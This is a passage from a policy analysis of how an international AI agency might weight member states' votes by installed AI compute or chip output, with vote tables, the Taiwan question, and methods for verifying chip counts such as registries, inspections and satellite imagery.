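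The American share is at least as large when measured by ownership. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. That figure excludes SpaceX and many smaller American cloud companies. If American companies own half of the compute that belongs to neither these five nor China, the American total is about 80 per cent.

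These ownership estimates are rough. Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's statements that its four or five biggest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, divides that half using analysts' estimates, then adjusts for each company's capital spending. The adjustment raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's sales in 2025 from about 11 to about 13 per cent. Many of the errors wouldn't affect votes, however, because attributing some of Microsoft's chips to Meta leaves the American total unchanged.

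There are no comparable national figures for compute counted by user. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five leading AI developers, not countries. Counting by user would presumably raise China's share, because Chinese companies rent compute abroad.

### Who makes the chips?

Taiwan would hold the overwhelming majority of producers' votes if they were weighted by where chips are fabricated. TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Its factory in Arizona now makes some of Nvidia's processors, but there is no good public figure for how many. The calculations below assume that the Arizona factory accounts for 5 per cent of world output, with a range from 0 to 10 per cent.

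If chips are counted by where their designer has its headquarters, the United States would hold most of the votes. Epoch AI's sales estimates for the first three quarters of 2025 add up to about 9.7 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia accounts for 62 per cent, Google for 19, Amazon for 10 and AMD for 5, which gives American designers 96 per cent. Huawei accounts for the other 4 per cent. Epoch AI found that Google's shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, but a shift from Nvidia to Google doesn't affect the national totals.

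China's share is again uncertain. The sales data include only one Chinese designer, Huawei, and Epoch AI warns against taking its ranges for Huawei's unit sales too literally. TSMC also made the processors inside some of Huawei's chips, so a strict fabrication rule would count those chips for Taiwan.

Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). This reflects Nvidia's lost sales in China more than Huawei's size. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. If Nvidia still has about 60 per cent of the market, Huawei has less than 2.5 per cent. Allowing for other Chinese designers, 4 per cent is a reasonable guess for China as a whole, with a range of 2 to 6 per cent. Without access to foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to about 1 per cent of Nvidia's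 by 2028.

A formula that counted only high-bandwidth memory would instead give South Korea the most votes, about 800, because its companies made about four fifths of the world's supply in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks how much memory, processor and packaging capacity the leading designers use, but a voting formula would also require data on which country each component came from.

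Ordinary trade statistics are too broad to use instead. According to World Trade Atlas, customs codes for chips and computers do not separate AI chips from ordinary processors and PCs. Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds* describes a study by the insurer Allianz Trade that puts China first in exports of "AI-enabling" goods in 2025, with 18 per cent, ahead of Taiwan with 12 and Hong Kong with 11. If an agency copied the timber formula's export votes and used categories this broad, China would get more votes than Taiwan because of goods that have little to do with training AI systems.

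### How would 1,000 votes be divided?

Suppose an AI agency has two classes of members, as the timber agreement does, and the class with chips or chip factories has ten members: the United States, China, Taiwan, the European Union (voting as one), Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. The other states hold 1,000 votes of their own.

The table counts installed compute by location and chip output by place of fabrication. It gives the United States 72 per cent of installed compute and China 10. There are no good national figures for the remaining 18 per cent. Europe 2031 assumes that Europe will have about 5 per cent in 2031, so the table gives the EU 5 per cent now and divides the other 13 equally among the seven remaining members. Taiwan has 91 per cent of chip output, the United States 5 and China 4.

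The version of the timber agreement's formula used here divides 400 votes equally among the ten members, 300 according to installed compute and 300 according to chip output. It leaves out the agreement's regions.

| Votes out of 1,000 (range) | All by installed compute | All by chip output | Half and half | Timber pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 720 (670–780) | 50 (0–100) | 385 (335–440) | 271 (241–304) |
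| China | 100 (80–150) | 40 (20–60) | 70 (50–105) | 82 (70–103) |
| Taiwan | 19 (9–37) | 910 (840–980) | 464 (425–509) | 319 (295–345) |
| European Union | 50 (25–100) | 0 | 25 (13–50) | 55 (48–70) |
| Each of the six others | 19 (9–37) | 0 | 9 (5–19) | 46 (43–51) |

The top of the American range for installed compute is the United States' share of the newest chips. The bottom assumes that China has 15 per cent and that all the missing chips are now counted in the American total. China's range comes from the smuggling estimates. The ranges for the EU and the smaller holders reflect that their figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The votes in each column must add up to 1,000, so the ends of the ranges can't all be right at once.

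Moving from installed compute to chip output would take 670 votes from the United States and give Taiwan 891. China would lose 60, and the other seven members, including the EU, would lose all of theirs. The EU would lose its votes even though a Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, because the measure counts only finished chips, not the equipment used to make them.

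The six small holders do best under the timber pattern, which gives each of them more than twice as many votes as installed compute alone. Almost all of these are equal votes, like Trinidad and Tobago's in the timber council. China does best under installed compute, but its total stays close to 100 under all four measures.

### Could one state decide alone?

If the class with chips follows the timber producers' voting rules and everyone votes, 501 votes pass an ordinary decision, 667 pass an important one, and 334 block an important one.

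The United States could carry the class by itself on any decision, even with 670 votes, if votes were based on installed compute, and Taiwan could do so if they were based on chip output. The other class could still reject whatever the dominant member wanted, but the votes of the remaining nine members of the first class would not affect the outcome.

Under the half-and-half formula, neither the United States nor Taiwan could normally pass anything alone, but both could block important decisions. At the bottom of its range, the United States would have 335 votes, barely enough to block. Taiwan would need only a few small allies for an ordinary majority, and none at the top of its range.

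The timber pattern comes closest to preventing a single-member veto. The United States falls 63 votes short of a veto and Taiwan 15 short, though Taiwan's range extends past the threshold. Together the two could pass an ordinary decision but not an important one. The United States and China could jointly block an important decision, which is plausible because both might object to intrusive inspections.

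This result assumes the equal votes are not divided by region. If the agency first split the 400 equal votes among three regions, as the timber council does, and the United States were the only member from the Americas, the United States would get 133 equal votes instead of 40. Its total would rise to 364, enough for a veto. It would then have an interest in keeping Canada and Brazil out of the class.

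A cap on votes, like the 400-vote limit in the cocoa agreement, would have odd effects when holdings are this concentrated. Under installed compute, the United States would drop to 400 votes and the surplus would go to the others in proportion to their holdings, giving China 214. Under chip output, capping Taiwan at 400 would leave 600 votes for the only two other members with any output. The United States would get 333 and China 267, although they make only 5 and 4 per cent of the world's chips. Even with the cap, the United States under installed compute, or Taiwan under chip output, could block important decisions alone, unless the treaty copied the old coffee rule that at least two countries must oppose a proposal to defeat it.

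### Attribution can matter more than stock or flow

The next table keeps the same shares but changes the attribution rule. The value-added row assumes that the value of every non-Chinese chip is divided in the same way as the B200's, with four fifths of the memory's value attributed to South Korea. This assumption is crude, given how Amazon and Google supply themselves with chips.

| Votes out of 1,000 | United States | China | Taiwan | South Korea |
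|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed compute, by location | 720 | 100 | 19 | 19 |
| Installed compute, by owner | about 800 | about 100 | about 10 | about 10 |
| Chip output, by place of fabrication | 50 | 40 | 910 | 0 |
| Chip output, by designer's headquarters | 960 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Chip output, by value added | about 720 | about 40 | about 120 | about 100 |

If votes are based on installed compute, counting it by owner instead of by location moves about 80 votes to the United States. Norway or Malaysia might lose most of the votes they get from foreign-owned data centres, but the United States would dominate either way.

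If votes are weighted by chip output, the United States' total depends heavily on how output is attributed to countries. It has 50 votes if chips are counted where they are made and 960 if they are counted where the company is headquartered, a difference of 910. Switching from installed compute to output by place of fabrication changes its total by 670. Two governments that agree to weight votes by chip output could therefore be further apart on the US total than two that disagree about whether to use installed compute or chip output.

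The half-and-half formula is a compromise between the United States and Taiwan only if output is credited to the country where the factories are. If it is credited to the country where the company has its headquarters, the United States gets 840 votes, more than from installed compute alone. Under the timber pattern it would get 544, enough to pass an ordinary decision alone. American negotiators would therefore have little reason to oppose chip output as a measure if they could write its definition.

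### What if Taiwan has no seat?

China claims Taiwan as its territory, and most governments don't recognise Taiwan as a state. Taiwan has had no seat at the United Nations since 1971. World Trade Atlas draws on trade data that list Taiwan as "Other Asia, nes", meaning "not elsewhere specified". Taiwan could still have a seat in an AI agency, because it belongs to the World Trade Organization as a separate customs territory. But China would probably object to any arrangement that treated Taiwan as a country, and an agency without China would lack the second-largest holder of AI compute.

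The treaty could seat Taiwan, ignore its chips or credit them to China. The table shows the main members' votes in each case, again counting output where the factories are. Taiwan isn't a member in the last two rows, so the equal votes under the timber pattern are split among nine members.

| Treatment of Taiwan | All by chip output | Half and half | Timber pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan is a member | Taiwan 910, US 50, China 40 | Taiwan 464, US 385, China 70 | Taiwan 319, US 271, China 82 |
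| Its chips count for nobody | US 556, China 444 | US 645, China 273 | US 431, China 208 |
| Its chips count for China | China 950, US 50 | China 534, US 385 | China 365, US 275 |

Ignoring Taiwan's chips, which may look like the diplomatic solution, would let the United States and China divide all the output votes on the basis of the 9 per cent of chips made elsewhere. China's total under the half-and-half formula would nearly quadruple. A new factory that made 1 per cent of the world's chips would also be worth about 100 output votes under the pure output formula, because so few other chips would count.

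If the chips were credited to China, the half-and-half formula would give it a majority because of factories that it doesn't run and whose best products American law stops it from buying. The United States would hardly sign such a treaty, and presumably Japan wouldn't either.

Assigning output votes by designers' headquarters would avoid the problem but would give the United States 960 of them. Using installed compute would nearly avoid it too. If Taiwan had no seat and votes followed installed compute alone, its 19 votes would go to the other nine members, including 14 to the United States.

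## Which measure could an agency check?

These formulas all need figures that an agency can defend when a member disputes them. The timber council takes its forest areas from FAO, which saves it most of this work. No international body publishes official counts of AI chips, so an AI agency would have to collect its own figures or rely on companies, customs services and research groups.

### How reliable are the forest figures?

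FAO publishes its Global Forest Resources Assessment every five years, and most of the data come from governments. For the 2025 edition, an official nominated by each country filled in 22 tables, cited the original data and explained any estimates or forecasts. About 30 experts checked the reports for completeness, correct use of definitions and internal consistency. FAO then asked each country's head of forestry to clear the report, and treated no reply as approval. For the countries and territories that sent nothing, FAO relied on 42 desk studies, which cover only 1.6 per cent of the world's forest. UN-REDD's *Global deforestation slows, but forests remain under pressure, FAO report shows* (2025) gives the world total as 4.14 billion hectares.

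This is a review, not an audit. The government whose votes depend on the figure both supplies it and approves it.

FAO warns readers not to compare one edition with another, because countries revise their old data when they get better information. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had 126 million hectares of forest in the 2020 edition and has about 139 million in the 2025 edition, although it lost forest throughout. At 4.9 million hectares a vote, that revision is worth nearly 3 forest votes to the African group. A country that clears 100,000 hectares loses a fiftieth of a vote, so revised data can outweigh years of deforestation.

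Satellite estimates can differ widely from official ones. FAO's 2025 figure for India's forest area, which comes from the Indian government, is about 73 million hectares. Global Forest Watch, an online platform that maps tree cover from satellite images, put India's tree cover at about 31 million hectares in 2010. Much of the gap comes from different definitions. India's forest survey counts land where tree crowns cover at least 10 per cent of the ground, including orchards and bamboo. Global Forest Watch normally requires 30 per cent cover and trees at least five metres tall.

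Canopy thresholds can't explain the whole difference, though. India's 2021 survey found about 41 million hectares with more than 40 per cent canopy cover. Global Forest Watch uses a lower threshold, so its figure should be larger than that, but it is smaller. Short trees and recent planting may account for some of the rest.

If every other country's figure stayed the same, India would have about 6.5 forest votes with 31 million hectares and 8.5 with 41 million, instead of 14.7. The 41 million figure may be closer to what the treaty intended, since the treaty refers to "closed" forests.

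FAO has also changed its definition of forest. Before its 2000 assessment, it counted land in industrialised countries as forest only if tree crowns covered at least 20 per cent of it. It then lowered the threshold to the 10 per cent it already used for developing countries. Largely as a result, Australia's recorded forest rose from about 41 million hectares to about 155 million. Australia is a consumer member, so its votes didn't change, but a producer with the same increase would have gained about 20 votes. FAO currently doesn't count oil palm plantations as forest. If it did, Indonesia's roughly 16 million hectares of them would bring it about 3 more votes.

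FAO's separate Remote Sensing Survey is designed to estimate regional and world totals, not to correct individual countries' figures. The timber council could commission national estimates from satellite images. Members would still argue about what counts as forest, but not about whether the trees exist or which country they are in.

### Counting chips where companies make them

An agency that counted chip output would have few places to visit. TSMC dominates packaging as well as fabrication, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory. In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten argue that this concentration makes it feasible to monitor production, and that any factory able to make frontier AI chips today would be too large and complex to keep secret.

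Inspectors could count silicon wafers, memory or finished chips. Suppose a factory processes 10,000 wafers for a chip like Nvidia's B200, which combines two large pieces of silicon, called dies. Each wafer has room for roughly 60 dies, so the factory makes about 600,000. That is enough for 210,000 chips if 70 per cent of the dies work, or 240,000 if 80 per cent do. Manufacturers rarely publish these success rates, so a count of wafers gives only a rough estimate of the number of chips.

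Counting memory stacks narrows the estimate. Each B200 needs eight stacks, so if the memory makers delivered 1.8 million, there would be enough for at most 225,000 chips. The best count is of finished chips leaving the packaging plant, because each one can carry a serial number. Inspectors can check that count against the other two. If the plant reported only 200,000 chips, they would want to know what had happened to the remaining 200,000 stacks.

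Epoch AI's component estimates measure memory in dollars, so a price rise could look like an increase in quantity. Its *AI chip components documentation* also points out that two AI chips can need very different amounts of each component, so an agency would have to know the chips' designs before it could convert components into chips.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) describes a more formal system. Factories would report their production and sales to an international registry. Inspectors would make regular and surprise visits, and compare the reports with factory logs, shipping documents and purchases by big cloud companies.

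These checks all depend on access. If inspectors couldn't enter Taiwan, an agency would be unable to count about nine tenths of chip output directly. If they couldn't enter China, the missing share would be only about 4 per cent, but it would be the hardest to estimate from outside.

### What accounts and customs records miss

Without inspectors, an agency would have to start from company accounts. These report revenue, but Epoch AI says that for most types of chip and most periods, companies don't disclose how many they sold. Its researchers divide Nvidia's and AMD's revenue among chip models and use prices to estimate how many of each were sold, so any error in the prices makes the estimates wrong. Google and Amazon put many of their own chips in their own data centres, so there is no sale of those chips to record. Accounts also seldom show which factory made a chip or which country it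 ended up in.

Customs records do name countries, but they have large gaps. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American think tank AEI, estimates from US chip use and production that the United States should account for about 15 per cent of world imports of chips of all kinds. The country reports importing $40 billion worth, or 3 per cent of the world total. Most of the rest presumably arrives inside phones, computers and servers. UN trade data also treat Hong Kong and mainland China as separate customs areas, so a chip that passes through Hong Kong on its way to the mainland can appear twice.

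Two countries' records of the same trade can also disagree. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion leaving for China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz treats the difference as a sign of smuggling. A sixfold difference is hard to explain by variation in how customs services classify or value goods.

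Some customs declarations are false. In October 2026 Malaysia announced that it had intercepted $12.2 million of AI servers declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). A formula that relied on customs data would have missed them.

### Finding chips in service

Installed compute is harder to count because the chips are in thousands of buildings. An agency could combine several methods.

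| Method | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | What a country or company claims to have | Whether the claim is true |
| Registry of serial numbers | Whether a factory made the chip and whether two countries are claiming it | Whether the chip is still where its last entry puts it |
| Site inspection | Which chips are in a building that day | What is in buildings that nobody has declared |
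| Electricity use | Roughly how much equipment is running | Whether the equipment is AI chips, and of what generation |
| Satellite images | Where the large data centres are and roughly how big they are | What is inside them, and where the small ones are |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes a registry in which owners would record each chip and its location, and every sale would require an update. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses building physical identifiers into chips, but warns that such measures may mean retrofitting or phasing out older chips already in use.

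This problem would soon matter less for votes. If recent growth rates continued, chips made after the registry opened would within a year account for most of the compute ever sold, and within two years for about 85 per cent.

Inspectors wouldn't have to look at every chip either. Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips and 1 per cent of them don't exist. If inspectors pick 300 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, they have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If 10 per cent don't exist, 30 checks give about the same chance.

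Proposals to restrict AI training require much closer supervision than a voting formula would. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, members accept continuous verification at declared sites and must switch off chips whose use the treaty's technical body can't verify. Its notes compare this verification to the International Atomic Energy Agency's round-the-clock surveillance of nuclear sites. To apply a voting formula, an agency would need to know only that the chips exist, where they are and whether they are in service, not what they are computing.

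Some chips could also report their own location. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) describes growing interest among American policymakers in using such methods against smuggling. One method times a chip's reply to a signal from a computer in a known place. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply within a millisecond shows that the chip is within about 150 kilometres of that computer. That may be enough to show that a chip isn't in China, but it may not be precise enough for assigning votes, because a chip within 150 kilometres of Singapore could be in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia.

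### What is visible from outside?

A data centre with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that it could fit in a 2,000-square-metre building, which would look odd from above because it would need the cooling equipment of a much larger one. A site with the equivalent of 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

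In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a computer program found every data centre above 10 megawatts from satellite images and missed all four below it. Four is a very small sample, and they acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. They also warn that nobody can rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner tries to conceal them.

Electricity records have similar limits. A constant load of 10 megawatts stands out, but it could belong to a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. Millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as a site with 100 H100s.

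Koopmanschap and Barten also use Epoch AI's data to show how much researchers can find from public sources. Of 20.2 million chips (probably H100-equivalents, the unit Epoch AI uses for this total), Epoch AI had matched 15 per cent to particular large data centres and 78 per cent to corporate owners. It was looking only for large sites, so an agency with legal powers should find many more. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the rest to an owner, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

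Estimates of smuggling to China are of a similar order of magnitude. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reaches its middle estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents by two methods. The first adds up reported cases of chips leaving legal supply chains and allows for undetected cases, which gives about 530,000. The second estimates sales by dealers inside China, which gives about 700,000. The rough agreement is encouraging, but the first method relies on a guess that investigators detect between 10 and 80 per cent of smuggling, and most of the uncertainty comes from guesses like this.

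### Do the books balance?

Output and installed compute are easier to check together than separately. A country's opening stock, plus its purchases, minus the chips that left service or left the country, should equal its closing stock. Nuclear inspectors do the same calculation for uranium and plutonium. They compare the amount a plant's records imply with the amount physically there, and call the difference "material unaccounted for".

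At plants that handle nuclear material as powders and liquids, some difference between the recorded and measured amounts is normal because no measurement is exact. Fuel assemblies are easier to check because inspectors can count them and read their serial numbers. Inspectors can do the same with chips, so a shortfall means that particular chips are missing or that someone's records are wrong.

Here is an invented country whose books don't balance.

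| Item | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Opening stock, from last year's inspection | 2,000,000 |
| New chips delivered, from exporters' records | + 3,000,000 |
| Chips retired, from disposal certificates | − 200,000 |
| Used chips sold abroad | − 300,000 |
| Expected closing stock | 4,500,000 |
| Closing stock that inspectors find | 4,050,000 |
| Shortfall | 450,000 |

The country explains that 250,000 of the missing units are new chips still in warehouses, and inspectors find them there. A company had scrapped another 50,000 without filing a certificate. That leaves 150,000 unexplained. The agency has their serial numbers, so it can search for them in other countries' declarations.

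Without the certificates, the agency would have to estimate retirements. A retirement rate of 0.1 a year would remove about 190,000 units from the opening stock, and a rate of 0.4 would remove about 660,000. The difference between those estimates is as large as the whole shortfall, so the agency couldn't tell whether anything was missing.

A surplus would also be suspicious, since it would suggest smuggled imports, unreported domestic production or chips borrowed for the inspection, as bags of coffee could have been. Together, members can't have more chips in service than the world's factories have made. If their declarations add up to more than that, someone is exaggerating, and duplicate or invented serial numbers may show who.

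The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, shows how hard it can be to interpret a gap between imports and holdings. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company and found about 86,000. It later visited more warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, but didn't say how many were there. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they didn't have Megaspeed's servers.

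Megaspeed denies smuggling and has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The first audit established that 50,000 chips weren't where the auditors looked, but it didn't establish where they were. An agency would also want to use its own inspectors rather than rely on the seller's or the owner's.

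An agency could also check records against data centre power capacity, without entering any buildings. Grunewald describes a Bangkok company that reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of AI servers. These would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

### Which unit should an agency use?

AI chips differ so much that the unit of measurement can determine which country ranks higher. Suppose one country has a million A100s, which Nvidia launched in 2020, and another has 300,000 B200s, which came out about four years later. An A100 does about 0.32 times as many operations per second as an H100, and a B200 about 2.5 times as many. The table is based on assumed values of 80 gigabytes of memory and 400 watts for an A100, and 192 gigabytes and 1,200 watts for a B200.

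| Unit | Country with 1,000,000 A100s | Country with 300,000 B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 769 votes | 231 votes |
| Memory | 581 | 419 |
| Electrical power | 526 | 474 |
| Operations per second | 293 | 707 |

Counting chips is simplest, but it treats a five-year-old chip as equal to a new one. Reports of smuggling can differ because some count chips and others measure computing power. Tavenner cites an estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips, while Epoch AI estimates 660,000 H100-equivalents. These are probably the same estimate in different units, since Epoch AI puts the number of chips at about 466,000.

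Memory matters because a large AI system has to fit in it, but the amount of memory doesn't determine how fast a chip can train one. Power is the easiest measure to check from outside, but it's a poor guide to computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that this hardware needs more than 10 gigawatts, or roughly 670 watts per H100-equivalent. An inspector who knew only the power figures and applied this average would estimate that the country with A100s had 600,000 H100-equivalents, almost twice what it has. The estimate for the country with B200s would be 540,000, although it has about 760,000.

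Operations per second come closest to what an agency wants to measure, and inspectors can use a chip's serial number to look up the rating for that model. But the rating depends on the kind of arithmetic. Epoch AI compares chips using 8-bit numbers. A B200 can work about twice as fast with 4-bit numbers, which an H100 isn't designed to handle, so a treaty that used each chip's fastest speed would count a B200 as about five H100s instead of 2.5. Ratings can also exceed what chips achieve in practice, as Epoch AI warns in its comparison of Huawei's chips with Nvidia's. The treaty should therefore specify the kind of arithmetic and have someone test each chip model, which is practical because there are few enough of them.

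### How precise must the figures be?

For votes, they don't have to be very precise. Votes depend on shares, so an error that affects every country equally cancels out. If a country's true share is *s* and the agency overstates its compute by a small fraction *e*, its share rises by about:

*s* × (1 − *s*) × *e*

Overstating a country's figure by a given percentage adds the most votes when the country has half of the total. A 5 per cent overstatement then adds about 12 votes out of 1,000. For a country with a tenth of the total, a 20 per cent overstatement adds about 18. Errors of this size matter when a member is close to a threshold. Under the timber pattern, Taiwan would be 15 votes short of a veto.

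Counting on different dates could distort the votes as much as miscounting. At recent growth rates, the world's stock rises about 8 per cent a month, so a country with a fifth of the total that counted its stock a month later than everyone else would gain about 13 votes. Shifting the year used for chip output by a month would have a similar effect. A treaty can prevent this by fixing a single date, as the cocoa agreement does for stocks of beans.

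An agency can also put the burden of proof on the member that wants the votes. If only verified chips count, a country gets no votes for a data centre it hides. Inspectors then have to check only the sites that members show them. They don't have to find hidden sites, which is the hardest problem that Koopmanschap and Barten identify.

Detecting a violation requires far more precision than allocating votes. If the world total in the invented example were 45 million H100-equivalents, the 150,000 unexplained units would be worth about 3 votes. Together in one data centre, they would be enough to break most of the proposed limits on AI training. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of clusters with as little computing power as 16 H100s. At the end of 2025, one vote out of 1,000 would have represented about 20,000 H100-equivalents, so an agency could get every member's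 votes right and still miss more than a thousand such clusters.

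## Which states should the votes favour, and what would each measure encourage?

An agency could count installed compute or chip output well enough to allocate votes, but it would still have to decide which states deserve them. Existing proposals for international AI bodies offer little help, because none that specifies a voting rule uses either measure.

### What do the proposals say about votes?

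The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, wrote the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty does not weight votes. Its Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, which fund the regular budget and must agree on every decision. Each can also veto the technical body's decisions. Other countries might join the council if they have significant power or "specific leverage over AI development". A country with many data centres or chip factories could qualify.

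Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) weights votes by money. It describes a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Governments would buy shares and vote in proportion to them. The United States would have 52 per cent and the other founding members 15 per cent together, and later investors could buy another 23 per cent. The last 10 per cent would go to countries that agree not to train the most advanced systems themselves, with half split equally and half by population.

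Under this plan the United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, so it could take most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a system, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The founders together hold 67 per cent, just enough to meet the first requirement. Companies could buy up to 23 per cent of the shares but couldn't vote with them. If they bought the full 23 per cent, the United States would have 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5 per cent. It could then meet the first requirement alone, but would still need two thirds of the founders to agree.

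The plan borrows from Intelsat, the organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Intelsat weighted votes by use of the system, which officials first estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes in 1964 and had a guaranteed minimum of 50.5 per cent. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed a further 12.5 per cent from other members, which meant winning some European votes. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if members hadn't agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 per cent, so with their support the United States could eventually pass such a decision without European votes.

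Telephone traffic is a flow, but its closest equivalent in AI is how much computing a country uses, not how many chips it makes. Forethought leaves the choice of weights for an AI body to future work.

Other proposals are further from the question. The campaign proposal *Harnessing AI* would give temporary voting advantages to superpowers and to countries that join early. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggests encouraging investors around the world to buy shares in the companies that develop AGI. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an agency to set standards, inspect developers and share the benefits of AI. The executive summary of *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent AI from causing human extinction, calls for international institutions that can survive rivalry between governments, but doesn't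 specify how those governments would vote.

The lack of detail isn't surprising. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes international proposals as conceptual or at an early stage of negotiation, and many depend on technology that isn't ready, such as chips that can prove what they have computed.

### The case for states that hold compute

States with large data centres can train and run the systems the agency would govern. Their companies would have to admit inspectors, keep records and give up training runs that broke the rules. An agreement would also achieve little without these states. AEI's *Towards consensus on AI science and governance*, a comment on the UN's efforts, warns that resolutions will be "effectively impotent" if a major AI developer such as the United States or China pulls back.

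That last argument is persuasive, but it supports a veto for both the United States and China, as in MIRI's draft, rather than votes in proportion to compute. If losing either country would make an agreement fail, the two are equally essential, even though the United States has seven times as many chips. Votes based on installed compute would give China only about 100 out of 1,000, far too few to block anything in its class.

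The cost of compliance is a better reason for proportional votes, since a country with twice as many data centres has roughly twice as many to inspect. This reason is weaker for limits on training, which would mainly affect the few companies that train the largest systems. A country whose chips mostly run finished systems for customers might lose very little.

Holders also have a conflict of interest. Coffee exporters had one too, because they voted on their own quotas, but if they set the quotas too high, the resulting glut hurt mainly the exporters. A training cap that is too high could hurt people anywhere.

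### The case for states that make chips

Few countries make chips or chipmaking machines, and those that do can cut off supply. Forethought would make the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany founding members of its project because their place in the chip supply chain gives them "hard power". If the United States tried to build AGI alone, these four countries could threaten to withhold chips or chipmaking machines, or to supply China instead. An agency could use the same power to enforce its rules by having chipmaking countries refuse to sell chips to any country that turned inspectors away.

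But chip output is a poor measure of that power. None of those four countries would get votes for output in the earlier calculation, because they mostly supply machines, materials and memory rather than finished AI processors. Taiwan would get 910 votes, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make Chinese participation more likely, though Taiwan could still buy shares later.

MIRI's draft treaty also suggests a way to get Taiwan's cooperation without making it a party. Taiwan isn't a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear facilities under an agreement that also involves the United States. The draft proposes a similar arrangement for chips. That might work well for inspections, but it would leave the largest chipmaker with obligations and no votes.

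Cutting off supply also works slowly. At a retirement rate of 0.2, more than four fifths of a country's chips would still be running a year after its last delivery. The MIRI draft raises a related objection to monitoring only new chips. New chips soon outnumber old ones, but the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

Buyers adapt too. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* calls the shortage of compute in China "a managed condition rather than a crisis". Chinese developers still want better chips and spend a lot of engineering time adapting their systems to domestic ones, but they have kept working.

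Makers don't need votes to use their power. Taiwan could stop a shipment whether it had 910 votes or none. The best argument for giving makers votes is that they might refuse to enforce rules they had no part in writing.

### What about everyone else?

Most countries have few AI chips and make none, but AI will still affect their people. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Developing countries were already pushing against weighted voting in the 1960s and 1970s, as *Lit review of some international organisations* notes.

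Compute may not spread more evenly over time. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) reports that the top 5 per cent of countries had 58 per cent of the capacity in the Top500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, in 1993 and 65 per cent in 2023. Three decades of cheaper computing didn't spread this capacity more evenly, although the list isn't a count of AI chips.

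Defenders of weighted votes reply that the states with the chips would ignore rules made by an equal vote. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly, where every country has one vote, appointed a 40-member scientific panel on AI after the United States asked for a recorded vote, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The panel went ahead despite an objection that its mandate was too broad. This doesn't really test the defenders' claim, because the panel only writes reports and doesn't need access to anyone's data centres, while an agency that enforced a training cap would.

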